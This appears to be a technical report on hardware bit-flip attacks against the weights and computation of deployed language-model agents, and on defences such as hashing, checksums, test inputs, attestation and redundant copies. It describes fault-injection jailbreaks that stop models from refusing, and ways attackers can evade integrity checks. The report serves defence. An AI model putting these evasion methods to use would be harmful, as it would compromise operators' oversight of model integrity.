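The number format affects how many bit flips an attacker needs. In *On Jailbreaking Quantized Language Models Through Fault Injection Attacks*, Zahran, Tahmasivand and colleagues (2025) simulated attacks meant to stop models from refusing harmful requests, across three models and four formats. The table gives the share of harmful requests that the models answered.

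| Weight format | After 25 flips | After 150 flips |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit floating point | 79–92% | 85–93% |
| 8-bit floating point | 3–17% | 1–67% |
| 8-bit integer | 26–52% | 74–86% |
| 4-bit integer | 42–84% | 81–85% |

The 8-bit formats make the attack harder, and 8-bit floating point resisted it best, but the 4-bit results show that fewer bits per weight do not necessarily make a model safer. An 8-bit format also does not protect against every attack goal, since Flip-Agent succeeded on 8-bit models with 50 flips. Converting a model that is already corrupted does not repair it. When Zahran and colleagues converted two corrupted 16-bit models to 8 bits, the rate of harmful answers changed by less than three percentage points. Operators therefore need to check the 16-bit original before converting it.

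*RegionAlign* (Wang, Larson and colleagues, 2026) showed that a malicious supplier can carry out part of an attack by making a model more fragile, without changing the value of any weight. The order of the terms in a sum doesn't affect the result, so the supplier can rearrange the weights in the file to gather sensitive ones in one small region of memory and leave the model's behaviour practically the same. In one small model, a search of such a region found a single bit flip that raised perplexity from 11.5 to 68.3. The same search in the same region of the original arrangement found no flip that did noticeable harm.

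RegionAlign has no trigger and is designed only to make the model worse. Its advantage depended heavily on the region. In the hardware test, the researchers fired 2,500 electromagnetic pulses at a small Nvidia computer. Twelve changed stored weights, and none hit the chosen region. The immediate danger to an agent is slight, but the study undermines two common assurances. Good benchmark scores do not show how well a model withstands faults, and a fingerprint supplied with the file proves only that the file is the one the supplier prepared.

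### Questions for the operator

An assessor can learn a good deal without attempting an attack. Some of the questions below are about access to the memory, and others are about what would happen if an attacker gained that access.

| Question | Answer that leaves the agent exposed |
|---|---|
| Whose code can run on the GPU that holds the model? | Another customer's, or code that the agent itself writes |
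| Is ECC on, and who can confirm it? | It is off, or the provider won't say |
| Who can write to the server's memory or change its firmware? | Nobody keeps a list |
| Can an outsider get the weights, or those of a close relative? | The model is public, or a private version of a public one |
| Who prepared the model file, and in what format did it arrive? | A third party, and nobody compared it with the developer's release before converting it |
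| Which parts of the model does the protection cover? | Only the "critical" weights or the output layer |
| Against whom did you test your defences? | Random faults, or an attacker who didn't know about them |
| Do you record which tool the agent chose at each step, and does anyone compare those choices over time? | Only final answers, or only the bank's ledger |
| Which words would make a useful trigger, and what could one altered step then do? | Nobody has considered it, and no limit outside the model applies |

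The operator can answer the last question without knowing anything about hardware. For the bill-paying assistant, the triggers most useful to an attacker are probably the names of the suppliers with the largest bills. A supplier's name appears in every invoice it sends, so a fault with that trigger could affect every payment to that supplier and no others. The operator can list those suppliers, look up the largest sum the assistant may send to each without a person's approval, and use that figure as the possible loss from one payment.

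## Protecting the stored model and checking its integrity

The easiest way to protect a stored model is to use hardware settings that keep bits from flipping unnoticed. These settings reduce the number of faults but do not rule them out, so it is also important to compare the weights with a reference when they load and to check them repeatedly while the agent works.

### Settings to change first

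Nvidia revised its Rowhammer advice in August 2026, after the GPUThor attack. OSG (2026), a network of research computing centres, passed the advice on to its members. Nvidia recommends turning on ECC on every GPU that supports it, isolating the GPU from the host's memory, watching the error counters and reviewing who shares each GPU. A new driver alone does not solve the problem because the fault is in the memory hardware.

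Turning on ECC uses some memory and reduces speed somewhat, and it is not enough by itself because GPUThor bypassed it. AMD also offers ECC for graphics cards with GDDR6 memory. AMD's *GPUHammer* (2025) lists the product lines that use this memory but not which of them have ECC, so owners have to check their own cards.

Isolation depends on the IOMMU, a hardware unit that limits which parts of the host's main memory a device may read or write. According to OSG, Nvidia advises that a properly configured IOMMU can block or substantially limit attacks that use flipped bits to take control of the host. But Lin and colleagues assumed the IOMMU was on in the GPUThor attack and still took control of the host, so operators should not rely on it. Because the IOMMU only restricts devices' access to host memory, it also does not protect the weights in GPU memory from software on the host.

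An ordinary user can read the number of corrected errors on an Nvidia card with the standard tool nvidia-smi, so the program around the bill-paying assistant could check it before each payment and pause if it has risen. After an error that ECC cannot repair, resetting an Ampere-generation card can take up to 20 minutes on a cloud system. During the reset, the card permanently replaces the affected memory row with a spare. After nine such errors in one memory bank, or 512 in the whole memory, the card sets a flag marking itself as defective and due for return.

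Lin and colleagues found that the card keeps running for about 10 milliseconds after such an error is detected, during which a program could still use the wrong data. An operator should therefore treat the last thing an agent wrote before such a crash as suspect.

Besides avoiding shared GPUs, operators can use software that separates programs in a computer's main memory. *Bit-Flip Attacks on Quantized Neural Networks without Knowledge of Model Parameters* (Abumandour, Ramichetty et al., 2026) cites one such system, Citadel, that takes up 7.2 percent of the memory on average, and another, ZebRAM, that can take up 50 percent. If the agent writes and runs its own code, that code should run on a machine with no access to the model's GPU.

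None of these settings stops an intruder with administrator rights from writing new weights into GPU memory. Operators can give those rights to as few people and programs as possible, but beyond that they have to check the weights directly.

### Verifying the weights at load

A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any size into a short fingerprint, which is 256 bits long for the widely used SHA-256. Changing even one bit of the file changes the fingerprint, and nobody knows a practical way to build a second file with the same fingerprint. The operator checks the downloaded model by comparing its fingerprint with the one the developer published.

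Someone who can replace the model file on a download site can often replace the fingerprint next to it. A developer can guard against this by signing the fingerprint with a private key, so that anyone with the matching public key can confirm it came from the developer. A signature does not protect against a dishonest supplier, as in the RegionAlign attack.

The weights in GPU memory rarely match the file byte for byte, because the serving software may convert them to another format, merge some tables or split the model across two GPUs. Later checks therefore need a second fingerprint, which the operator takes from GPU memory immediately after loading. If a bit flipped during loading, the operator would record the damaged model's fingerprint as the correct one. The operator can make this mistake unlikely by loading the model on two machines with the same software and settings and comparing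 the fingerprints taken from their GPU memory.

Verifying a model when it is loaded doesn't detect later corruption. *SILK* (Qi, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) starts from this limitation, because an accelerator keeps fetching weights from memory long after authenticating them. If a bit flips five minutes after the check, the developer's signature is still valid, and the assistant makes 360 tool calls in the next hour with a corrupted model.

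### How many actions pass before a check finds the fault

Repeating the check limits how long a flipped weight can go unnoticed. Suppose the operator checks all the weights every *T* seconds and the assistant makes one tool call every ten seconds. A fault that arises just after a check affects *T*/10 calls before the next check. The average is half that if faults are equally likely at any moment between checks. With a check every ten minutes, a fault affects up to 60 calls, and 30 on average. If paying one bill takes five calls, 60 calls include 12 payments.

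A full check has to read all 54 GB of weights. If the GPU reads its memory at 2,000 GB per second, an assumed speed for a fast data-centre card, the check takes 54 / 2,000 = 0.027 seconds. The GPU reads the same 54 GB to generate each token, so a check takes about as long as generating one extra token.

| Interval between checks | Calls before detection, at most | Calls before detection, on average | Share of GPU time |
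|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 360 | 180 | 0.00075% |
| 10 minutes | 60 | 30 | 0.0045% |
| 1 minute | 6 | 3 | 0.045% |
| At every call, before the program runs it | 0 | 0 | 0.27% |

These times are lower limits, because they assume that the check is calculated as fast as the weights are read. A simple sum may be that fast, but a cryptographic hash needs more arithmetic per byte. Moving the calculation from the GPU to the host is slower still. At an assumed link speed of 25 GB per second, copying the weights to the host takes 2.2 seconds before any hashing. That delay may be acceptable before a payment, but it would slow the agent if repeated at every step.

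The program should check the weights after the model has written the payment order and before sending it. A flipped weight stays flipped, so if this check finds no errors, the weights were also intact during earlier steps, such as looking up the account number. A check made before the model wrote the order would miss any flip that happened afterwards. An intruder with write access to the memory can still evade detection by restoring the original weights before each check.

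On a busy server, running a separate check for each call uses a lot of GPU time. With 100 conversations, each making a call every ten seconds, the server would need ten checks per second, which would take 27 percent of the GPU's time. It can instead run one check per second and hold every new call until the next check passes. That takes 2.7 percent of the GPU's time and delays each call by about half a second on average.

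### Checksums for groups of weights

A fingerprint of the whole model shows that something changed, but not where. Image recognition researchers therefore developed checksums for small groups of weights, which the computer can compare while the model runs.

Li, Rakin and colleagues (2021), in *RADAR*, designed such a scheme for 8-bit integer weights. It forms groups from weights that lie far apart in a layer. A secret key determines whether each weight counts as positive or negative, and the scheme adds up the results to get a sum *M*. It stores only two bits for each group:

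S_A = ⌊*M*/256⌋ mod 2 and S_B = ⌊*M*/128⌋ mod 2,

where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. Take a small group with the weights 16, −3, 40 and 7, and suppose the key reverses the sign of the second. The sum is 16 + 3 + 40 + 7 = 66, and both stored bits are 0. Flipping the highest bit of the first weight changes it from 16 to −112. The sum falls to −62 and both bits become 1, so the scheme raises an alarm. Flipping the lowest bit changes 16 to 17 and the sum to 67. Both stored bits remain 0, and the flip goes unnoticed.

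Li and colleagues accepted this blind spot because the attack they wanted to stop nearly always flips the highest bit of a weight. Ten such flips cut the accuracy of ResNet-18, an image model, from about 70 percent to 0.18 percent. RADAR detected 9.6 of the ten on average. It then set every weight in the damaged groups to zero, which brought accuracy back to about 61 percent with groups of 512 weights. The check added 1.8 percent to the running time, compared with almost 10 percent for CRC, a standard checksum. For an agent that pays bills, using the alarm to trigger a reload from a sound copy is more useful than partly repairing the model.

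An attacker who knows the method can add bit flips that offset each other in a group's sum. In the researchers' test, this greatly reduced detection when each group contained neighbouring weights, but not when the groups combined distant weights in a secret arrangement. The attacker can also avoid flipping the highest bits, although ruining the smaller test model then took about 30 flips instead of ten. Storing a third bit per group extends the check to the second-highest bit of each weight.

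Javaheripi and Koushanfar (2021), in *HASHTAG*, hash the layers that an attacker is most likely to target. The method uses a secret order of the weights and a table *T* that contains the numbers 0 to 255 in random order. Starting from a fixed value, it combines the current hash *h* with the next weight *x* by exclusive-or and looks up the result in the table:

*h*ₙ = *T*(*h*ₙ₋₁ ⊕ *x*ₙ).

Since no two entries in the table are equal, a change to a single weight always changes every later value of *h*, including the final one. If several weights change, the errors have a 1 in 256 chance of canceling in each layer. Javaheripi and Koushanfar report that the method detected every attack in their tests with no false alarms and took under 1 percent of the running time on a small GPU. All the tests used image models.

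#### The small tables that these schemes leave out

When developers convert a model to 8-bit integers, they usually keep some small tables in a more precise format. These include the normalisation weights of language models and the constants that some layers add to their results. Abumandour and colleagues found that most of the vulnerability to bit flips is in these tables. A single random flip in them cut ResNet-18's accuracy by a median of 75 percentage points, while the median change from a flip in an 8-bit weight was zero.

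Their attack, CoarseHammer, can use a flip at any bit of these tables, so an attacker needs to know the model's architecture but not its weights. When the researchers injected the flips through software, the attack reduced ten models, including four language models with 1.5 to 3.8 billion weights, to random guessing in 81.5 to 100 percent of runs. The median successful run needed at most 24 flips. The researchers also carried out the attack with Rowhammer on a real computer, in main memory and not on a GPU.

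Abumandour and colleagues argue that three older checks would miss their attack, CoarseHammer. RADAR covers the highest bits of the 8-bit weights, and HASHTAG covers the layers that a search for the most harmful bits would choose. *NeuroPots* (2023) plants decoy weights to attract such a search and puts checksums on the decoys. The researchers infer this from how the schemes work and did not test the attack against any of them. Their argument is convincing because a checksum cannot detect changes in data it doesn't cover.

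Leaving out the scale factors that integer weights share creates another gap. *Rotated Robustness* cites evidence that existing protection for critical bits is insufficient against attacks on these factors. Operators can close both gaps by fingerprinting everything the software loads. This adds almost no work because the extra tables are tiny compared with the weights.

### Checks built into the model

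A program can check the model by giving it a fixed test input and seeing whether the result has changed, instead of reading all the weights. LM-Fix, by Tahmasivand, Zahran and colleagues (2025), does this for language models on existing GPUs. While the model is known to be sound, the program feeds it the test text, lets it generate one token and saves the numbers from the last layer before the model chooses a word. Later, it repeats the test after each answer and holds the answer back until the new numbers exactly match the saved ones.

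One study injected 500,000 single bit flips into each of ten models with 1 to 30 billion weights. Longer test texts revealed more of the flips.

| Length of test text | Single flips detected | Added running time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 token | 8–48% | 0.3–0.7% |
| 200 tokens | 91.1–99.8% | 1.0–7.7% |
| 1,000 tokens | 96.8–99.9% | 3.5–28.9% |

The abstract gives a detection rate above 94 percent, but five of the ten models fell below that with 200 tokens. The two models in bfloat16, the format of the example model, reached 91.4 and 93.6 percent. Most of the undetected flips were in the lowest bits and did not meaningfully change perplexity. This suggests they did little harm to the model's general ability, but perplexity is an average over a text, so it is a poor measure of whether one digit of an account number has changed.

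Tahmasivand and colleagues also tested LM-Fix against PrisonBreak and one other attack that makes models answer harmful requests. On one model with 3 billion weights, LM-Fix detected both attacks every time, with each attack flipping 5 to 25 bits. However, the attackers did not know about the test text. Coalson and colleagues' defences against PrisonBreak also looked strong until the attacker planned for them, so the operator should keep the test text secret and change it regularly.

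A test text can reveal only faults in the weights it uses. A model stores a separate list of numbers, called an embedding, for every token in its vocabulary, and a 200-token text uses at most 200 of these lists as input. *Rotated Robustness* mentions an attack, TrojBits, that flips bits in embeddings. For the bill-paying assistant, the test text should at least contain the suppliers' names. In a mixture-of-experts model, damage to an expert can also go undetected if the text never activates that expert.

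Because the comparison is exact, small numerical differences between runs can also cause false alarms. Running the test by itself with fixed settings prevents many of these but interrupts other work.

#### Hiding repair information in the weights

*SANAI* (Rahaman, Lobo and colleagues, 2026) repairs flipped bits rather than only detecting them. It first damages each layer in turn to find the sensitive ones. It then groups the weights in those layers into sets of 12 and computes check bits for the highest four bits of each weight. It hides these check bits in the lowest bits of less sensitive layers, where they hardly affect the model. A secret key determines which weights form a group and how to read the hidden bits. When the chip reads the weights, it can correct up to 12 wrong bits in each group.

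The tests covered ten language models with 82 million to 13 billion weights. A targeted attack lowered Llama-3-8B-Instruct's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, from 70.0 to 37.0 percent, and SANAI restored it to 70.0. With random faults, models stayed within about one percentage point of their original accuracy even when 12 percent of the bits in the affected layers were wrong. That error rate is more than two thousand times the rate GPUThor reached on its most vulnerable card.

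The 12 percent figure depends on where the faults fall, because the basic tests leave the layers that hold the check bits intact. A group has 48 protected bits, so about six of them are wrong at this rate, well within the repair limit of 12. If its 88 check bits had the same error rate, the group would have about 16 wrong bits in all, too many to repair. At much lower error rates, the location of the faults makes little difference.

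SANAI also leaves parts of the model exposed. In its basic arrangement, it can protect about 48 percent of the weights without extra memory, and the language-model tests excluded the embeddings and the output layer. Its fast checker is a circuit design for a small accelerator. The bits it hides in the weights change their values, so the developer's fingerprint no longer matches and the operator has to take a new one.

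### Faults outside the weights

A model with intact weights can still give a wrong answer if a fault corrupts its intermediate values, KV cache or program code. Intermediate values are too short-lived to have an earlier fingerprint to check against. The KV cache and program code stay in memory longer, and both can be checked to some extent.

#### The KV cache

When vLLM reuses a stored part of the KV cache, it does not check whether the data has changed. Yamamoto and Matsuura propose computing a hash when the server stores a completed block and checking it each time a new request reuses the block. If the hash no longer matches, the server discards the block and recomputes it from the original text. They argue that a fast hash without cryptographic strength is enough, because a bit-flip attack cannot write arbitrary bytes. That argument does not cover an intruder who writes to memory through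 software. Protecting against such an intruder would require a hash with a secret key.

This check suits the assistant's shared instructions. If they are 5,000 tokens long, their cache is about 330 MB and crosses the assumed 25 GB per second link in 13 milliseconds. But the server compares hashes only when a request reuses a block, so the check misses a bit flip later in the same conversation. It also cannot detect a value that was already wrong when the server stored it. The 48 layers of the example model that keep a running state need a different method, because that state changes with every token.

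#### Compiled model code

Some developers compile a model into a standalone program, which turns its sequence of calculations into machine code. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Compiled Models, Built-In Exploits*, attacked this code rather than the weights. They examined 16 neural networks compiled with two widely used tools and found an average of 16,599 vulnerable bits in each. Rowhammer attacks on ordinary computer memory took an average of 1.4 bit flips to reduce a network to random guessing, and 71.1 percent of them succeeded with a single flip.

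The attacker did not need to know the weights. Chen and colleagues compiled other models with the same structure, which had largely the same machine code, and looked for bits that were vulnerable in all of them. About 70 percent of the bits they predicted were also vulnerable in the victim model, compared with 2 percent for a simple baseline. Converting the weights to integers did not stop the attack, because it did not change the weights.

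The study did not involve agents or GPUs, but the GPUBreach attack on Nvidia's matrix library exploited the same gap in GPU memory. Operators therefore need to check the program and its libraries too, preferably in memory as well as on disk. A test input such as the one in LM-Fix runs through the same code, so it would probably reveal damage severe enough to ruin the answers. *BITSHIELD* (Chen, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) presents a defence specifically for compiled models. According to Abumandour and colleagues, it does not cover the many models that run in general frameworks such as PyTorch.

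### What attestation and encrypted memory prove

An intruder who controls the server can defeat any of these checks by keeping an untouched copy of the weights and running the check on that copy. Remote attestation makes this harder, and is most useful on a rented GPU. The chip uses a key built in by the manufacturer to sign a report containing hashes of the firmware and software that started on the machine. The customer compares these hashes with the expected values before trusting the machine with any data.

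Attestation shows which software started, and it covers the weights only if that software also fingerprints them and includes the result in the report. Like a check at load, the report cannot reveal a bit that flips after the fingerprints are taken. A new signed report will also miss the fault if the chip reuses the original fingerprints without reading the memory again.

Confidential computing adds protection while the program runs. Depending on the product, the hardware encrypts the memory or blocks the host's software from accessing it. This can stop an administrator or intruder from reading the weights or writing chosen values into them, but encryption alone does not detect a flipped bit.

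Encryption changes what a flip does. AES-XTS, a common method, encrypts memory in 16-byte blocks, each holding eight bfloat16 weights. When one encrypted bit flips, decryption turns the whole block into effectively random data. Wang and colleagues note in the RegionAlign paper that a fault in encrypted memory can therefore change many weight bits, though they did not test this. A random bfloat16 number has its highest exponent bit set half the time, so the chance that at least one of eight random weights has it set is 1 − 1/2⁸, or 99.6 percent. Most numbers with that bit set are enormous. Encryption therefore prevents an attacker from making a precise change, but it makes an accidental flip that ECC fails to repair much more likely to ruin the model's output. For the bill-paying assistant, ruined output may be safer than a subtle error.

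To detect the flip itself, the chip has to authenticate data on every read from memory. SILK, Qi and colleagues' design, does this for the weights, the KV cache and other values stored off the chip. It hides a short check that depends on a secret key in every few hundred bytes. The chip may start calculating once the first checks pass, but it holds back the results until it has authenticated all the data used to produce them. In the tampering tests, altered data never led to an output.

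SILK had little effect on read time or model quality in simulation. Reading all the weights of a model with half a billion parameters took 0.41 percent longer, compared with 1.95 percent for a more conventional design, and the hidden checks raised the perplexity of 4-bit models by less than 0.4 percent on average. But SILK requires a new circuit that an operator cannot add to an existing GPU, and this circuit and its memory came to a quarter of the area of the small test accelerator. The design also assumes that everything inside the chip works correctly. If a defective arithmetic unit computes a wrong value, the chip adds a valid check to that value when it writes it to memory.

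## Detecting wrong computation by checksums and repeated inference

A defective arithmetic unit can produce a wrong account number from intact weights, and a fingerprint of the stored weights would not reveal the error. To detect it, a program has to test the calculation itself. It can compare sums that must agree if the GPU multiplied correctly, or run the same step again and compare the results. Both methods miss a flipped weight unless the operator sets them up to catch it, because the weight is already wrong when the calculation begins.

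### How a checksum tests a multiplication

Most of a model's arithmetic consists of multiplying a table *A* of intermediate values, with one row per token, by a table *B* of weights. A small example is

A = [[1, 2], [3, 4]] and B = [[5, 6], [7, 8]],

where each inner bracket is one row. The product is [[19, 22], [43, 50]], and its columns add up to [62, 72]. The program can also get these sums without the product. It adds up the columns of A, which gives [4, 6], and multiplies that single row by B: 4 × 5 + 6 × 7 = 62 and 4 × 6 + 6 × 8 = 72. If the GPU had written 51 instead of 50, the columns of the product would add up to [62, 73], and the mismatch would reveal the error. Engineers call this method algorithm-based fault tolerance. For tables with 4,096 rows and columns, the product takes about 69 billion multiplications and the shortcut about 17 million.

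If a bit flip has changed the stored weight 8 to 9, the product becomes [[19, 24], [43, 54]], and its columns add up to [62, 78]. The shortcut also gives 4 × 6 + 6 × 9 = 78 for the second column because it uses the same corrupted B, so the check passes although half of the product is wrong.

The program can detect the error using the row sums of B that it saved while B was intact, which were 5 + 6 = 11 and 7 + 8 = 15. Multiplying A by [11, 15] gives the row sums that the product should have, 1 × 11 + 2 × 15 = 41 and 3 × 11 + 4 × 15 = 93. The rows of the corrupted product add up to 43 and 97, so both fail the check.

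Saving these sums also saves time. Kosaian and Rashmi (2021), in *Arithmetic-Intensity-Guided Fault Tolerance for Neural Network Inference on GPUs*, explain that a developer can compute them once and reuse them for every request, since the weights stay the same. This saves the most time when the model writes one token for a single conversation. Matrix A then has only one row, so the column check repeats the entire multiplication, while the row check needs one multiplication per saved sum. The sums also take up little memory, since a table of 16.8 million weights needs only 4,096 of them. However, they detect fewer errors than a hash. If one flip changes 7 to 6 and another changes 8 to 9, the row still adds up to 15 and the check passes.

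A second set of sums can be used to locate and correct an error. *V-ABFT* (Gao, Hua and Chen, 2026) describes sums in which each entry is multiplied by its column number. The weighted sums for the rows of B are 5 + 2 × 6 = 17 and 7 + 2 × 8 = 23, so the weighted sum of the product's second row should be 3 × 17 + 4 × 23 = 143. The corrupted row [43, 54] has a weighted sum of 43 + 2 × 54 = 151, which is 8 too high, while its plain sum is 4 too high. Dividing 8 by 4 gives 2, so the error is in column 2, and subtracting 4 from 54 restores the correct value of 50. This method works only if a row contains a single error. It corrects the product but not the stored weight.

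### Telling a fault from rounding

The sums in the example agree exactly because they contain small whole numbers. A GPU rounds floating-point results, so the two sums differ slightly even without a fault, and the program must treat only differences above some threshold as faults. The traditional threshold comes from a limit on rounding errors that holds only if *K* × *u* is at most 0.01, where *K* is the number of products in each sum and *u* is the rounding step of the number format. With 4,096 products, *K* × *u* is about 0.0005 in 32-bit floating point but about 32 in bfloat16, so the limit does not hold in bfloat16. *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (Ma, Pei and colleagues, 2025) reports that the traditional threshold caused false alarms on sound machines when used with bfloat16. Integer arithmetic does not have this problem, because integer sums are exact.

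Gao and colleagues calculate a new threshold for each row from its largest, smallest and average values. They saw no false alarms in 100,000 trials of each setting. In bfloat16, the method detected every flip in the four highest exponent bits but at most 20 percent of flips in the lowest exponent bit. It was less sensitive with larger tables, and for one kind of data, detection of flips in the third-lowest exponent bit fell from 73 percent to zero.

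In *Calibrating the Checksum*, Khosla (2026) instead measured how far the sums differ on a fault-free GPU, using about 80 million rows, and set the threshold so that one multiplication in a million should raise a false alarm. If a model does seven such multiplications in each of 64 layers, that is about one false alarm per nine million tokens, which is rare enough that the program can repeat the calculation each time. The table shows how often the check detected a single flipped bit in the product.

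| Flipped bit | Detected |
|---|---|
| Four highest exponent bits | 83% |
| Four lowest exponent bits | 69% |
| Sign | 78% |
| Four highest fraction bits | 5% |
| Three lowest fraction bits | 0% |

The check detected 76 percent of flips in the exponent, below the 90 percent target Khosla had set before collecting any data. The experiment used one GPU model and corrupted only the product, never the weights, so it does not show how well saved row sums would detect a flipped weight in bfloat16.

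Khosla also reports two mistakes that other developers could easily repeat. An early version of the check compared a single total for the whole product, and it missed all 1,800 sign and fraction flips in its test. Comparing row by row fixed the problem for sign flips. The second mistake was in the analysis program, which counted some of the largest errors as undetected because they produced a non-finite difference, for which its "greater than" comparison returned false. A check therefore has to treat any non-finite difference as a fault.

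#### Results on faulty hardware

Checksums performed much worse on defective chips than on injected faults. Ma and colleagues trained a small model on 15 machines known to compute wrongly, with a checksum in each linear layer (a layer that multiplies its input by a table of weights). The checksums raised frequent alarms on only one machine and few or none on the others. The errors may have been too small to exceed the threshold. The checks may also have made faults rarer by reducing the load on the chips, or the faults may have occurred outside the checked multiplications. The researchers used 32-bit numbers and tested training, not inference. Still, their result suggests that detection rates from injected faults overstate the rates an operator will get.

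Some methods also rest on doubtful assumptions about which faults occur. *ReaLM* (2025), which adapts checksums to LLM inference, considers only brief errors in the arithmetic. It assumes that memory always delivers correct data and that permanent faults are easy to find. But Zheng and colleagues found that the usual stress tests miss most defective GPUs.

#### Which parts to check

Checking every multiplication takes time and requires changes to many GPU routines. Huang and colleagues therefore put checksums only on layers that keep or reduce the width of the data, where errors do the most harm. These layers account for about 31 percent of the matrix arithmetic, and protecting them recovered 80 to 90 percent of the accuracy lost to faults. Like the column check in the example, this check multiplies the sums of the intermediate values by the weights in memory, so it would not detect a bit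 flip that had already changed a weight.

Attention, the part of the model that weighs tokens against each other, needs its own method because the normalisation step between its two multiplications invalidates the simple sums. In *Custom Algorithm-based Fault Tolerance for Attention Layers in Transformers*, Titopoulos, Alexandridis and Dimitrakopoulos (2025) designed a single checksum for the whole process, which needs a special circuit that adds 5.3 percent to the area of an attention accelerator. *FT-Transformer* (2025) presents another protected form of attention that adds 13.9 percent to the running time on average.

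### Limits on intermediate values

Instead of comparing sums, a program can check whether any value exceeds a limit. In *Revisiting Cauchy-Schwarz Norm Bounds for SDC Detection in LLM Inference*, Altenbernd, Everingham and colleagues (2026) take this limit from the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality. An entry of the product can't exceed the length of its row in A times the length of its column in B, where length is the square root of the sum of the squares. In the example, the row [3, 4] has length 5 and the column [6, 8] has length 10, so their entry can be at most 50, which is also its correct value. The check would catch an error that raised the entry to 51 but miss one that lowered it to 49.

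In a real model, the limit is usually far above the actual values. The tested version's limit is even looser because it uses a single limit for the whole product to save memory. The method still works because flips in the highest exponent bits produce values far above even a loose limit.

A flipped weight raises the limit along with the result. With 9 in place of 8, the column [6, 9] has length 10.8, so the limit rises to 54.1 and the wrong value of 54 passes. A limit of 50, calculated from the intact weights, would have caught the error. Altenbernd and colleagues also tried calculating the weights' lengths in advance to save time. This would give some protection against large changes in the weights, but they did not test it for that purpose.

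*FT2* (Sun, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) records the highest and lowest values in the most sensitive layers while the model writes its first token. It doubles these limits and, for all later tokens, cuts any value outside them back to the limit. Learning the limits beforehand from a large set of example texts took up to 217.5 hours on one GPU. With limits learned from the wrong kind of text, the model gave 1 to 2 percent fewer correct answers even without a fault.

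FT2 is designed for brief errors in the arithmetic. It argues that a fault during the first token does little damage to the limits it sets from that token, because a second fault is very unlikely to hit the same layer. That argument fails for a weight with a flipped bit, which distorts the same layer at every token, including the first.

| Method | Result with injected faults | Added running time |
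|---|---|---|
| Checksums with a threshold for each row (Gao and colleagues) | Detected all flips in the four highest exponent bits | 12% on a Huawei chip |
| One mathematical limit per product (Altenbernd and colleagues) | Detected 99% as much as checksums in ordinary models, 55% in expert routers | Under 5%, against 6–13% for checksums |
| Limits learned from the first token (Sun, Zhu and colleagues) | Cut the rate of wrong answers by 93% | 3.4% |

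In a mixture-of-experts model, an error too small to exceed any limit can still change which experts the router selects, so Altenbernd and colleagues recommend checksums there.

Limits also failed against a deliberate fault in stored data. When Abumandour and colleagues tested them on image models with integer weights, the limits in 91 percent of the layers they checked were the smallest and largest values that the format allows, so no wrong value could fall outside them. *LLMs in Cloud* (2026), a survey, describes a method that can reveal smaller shifts by comparing the distribution of the intermediate values with a profile recorded earlier.

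### Running the same step twice

A program can check a calculation by repeating it, without knowing the model's internals. Huang and colleagues tested a version in which the model generates the first token of its answer twice. To save computation, the second attempt reuses the KV cache and processes only the last token of the prompt again. If the two tokens differ, the program discards the answer and starts over. This detected 82.2 percent of the computation faults that would have reduced accuracy, and it made users wait 3.37 percent longer for the first token.

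Most of the undetected faults corrupted the KV cache while the model was reading the prompt. Both attempts then used the same damaged cache and produced the same wrong token. In the bill-paying assistant's payment call, the digits of the amount come after the first token, so the program would have to repeat the whole call to check them.

Repeating an inference can reveal a fault only if the fault affects the two runs differently. The table compares a repeat on the same GPU with a run on another GPU that has its own copy of the weights.

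| Fault | Repeat on the same GPU | Run on another GPU |
|---|---|---|
| Brief arithmetic error | Results can differ | Results can differ |
| Flipped weight | Same error twice | Results can differ |
| Defective arithmetic unit | Same error if the defect acts every time | Results can differ |
| Damaged KV cache block | Same error if both runs reuse the block | Results can differ if the second GPU builds its own cache |
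| Damaged model file or software bug | Same error twice | Same error twice |

Two processes that share the weights in one GPU's memory are using a single copy. The second copy must be in separate memory, and the operator should load it from a file with a verified fingerprint, because copying the weights from the first GPU would also copy any flipped bits.

### Three copies and common-cause faults

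With two copies, the program knows that something is wrong but not which copy to believe. With three, it can take the answer that at least two of them give. Suppose each copy is wrong in 1 percent of cases, independently of the others. The vote fails if two or three copies are wrong:

3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ = 0.000298,

or about 0.03 percent. This is a worst case, because it assumes that the wrong copies all give the same wrong answer. If they propose different amounts, there is no majority and the program can stop. The 1 percent is also only an illustration, and far above the rates that operators of large fleets report.

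The gain shrinks quickly when the copies can fail together. A common-cause fault affects several supposedly independent copies, for example because they all loaded the same damaged file or run the same faulty compiler. Suppose a tenth of the errors are of this kind. All three copies are then wrong together in 0.1 percent of cases, and each has a 0.9 percent chance of an independent error. The vote now fails with a probability of

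0.001 + 0.999 × (3 × 0.009² × 0.991 + 0.009³) = 0.00124,

or about 0.12 percent. Common-cause faults make up only a tenth of the errors but cause four fifths of the failed votes. More copies of the same kind would not help with that part. Loading the copies separately would reduce it, as would running them on different machines with different software versions. Using a different model goes further but requires another kind of comparison.

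If the assistant can wait for a person, two copies protect payments better than three. When both copies must agree, a wrong payment goes through in at most 0.01 percent of cases if errors are independent, or 0.11 percent if common-cause faults are included. But the two copies disagree about 2 percent of the time, and the payment then has to wait. A third copy lets the assistant continue after most of these disagreements.

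### Why two sound copies can differ

A disagreement between two runs points to a fault only if fault-free copies of the model normally agree, and often they don't. One reason is that most agents sample their words at random. Starting both runs from the same random seed removes this difference, but *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that a seed does not control rounding.

Rounding depends on the order in which the GPU adds numbers. Between 256 and 512, bfloat16 can represent only even numbers. Adding 1 to 256 gives 257, which rounds back to 256, and the same happens when the GPU adds another 1. If the GPU adds the two ones first, it gets 2 and then 258. GPUs usually keep more digits while adding, which makes real differences smaller, but these differences can still change the output when two tokens are almost equally probable.

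The order changes because a server processes many requests together in a batch. In one routine that *God Does Not Play Dice* (2026) examines, the number of requests in the batch determines how many parts the GPU splits a sum into. Repeating a request when the server is busier can therefore give a slightly different result on the same fault-free GPU. In mixture-of-experts models, the other requests can also affect which experts process a token, according to *DiFR* (2025), because each expert has limited capacity.

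Batch-invariant computation removes this source of variation. He and colleagues at Thinking Machines Lab wrote GPU routines that give the same result for a request whatever else is in the batch. *DiFR* points out that a run is then simple to check, because a second run on the same type of hardware and software must match it exactly. The serving programs vLLM and SGLang offer such routines, but these routines are slow. In a test described in *LLM-42* (2026), one request that needed exact results forced the whole batch onto the slower routines and cut the server's output by 56 percent. *CoRun* (2026) proposes keeping the faster routines and scheduling requests so that the batch always has the same shape.

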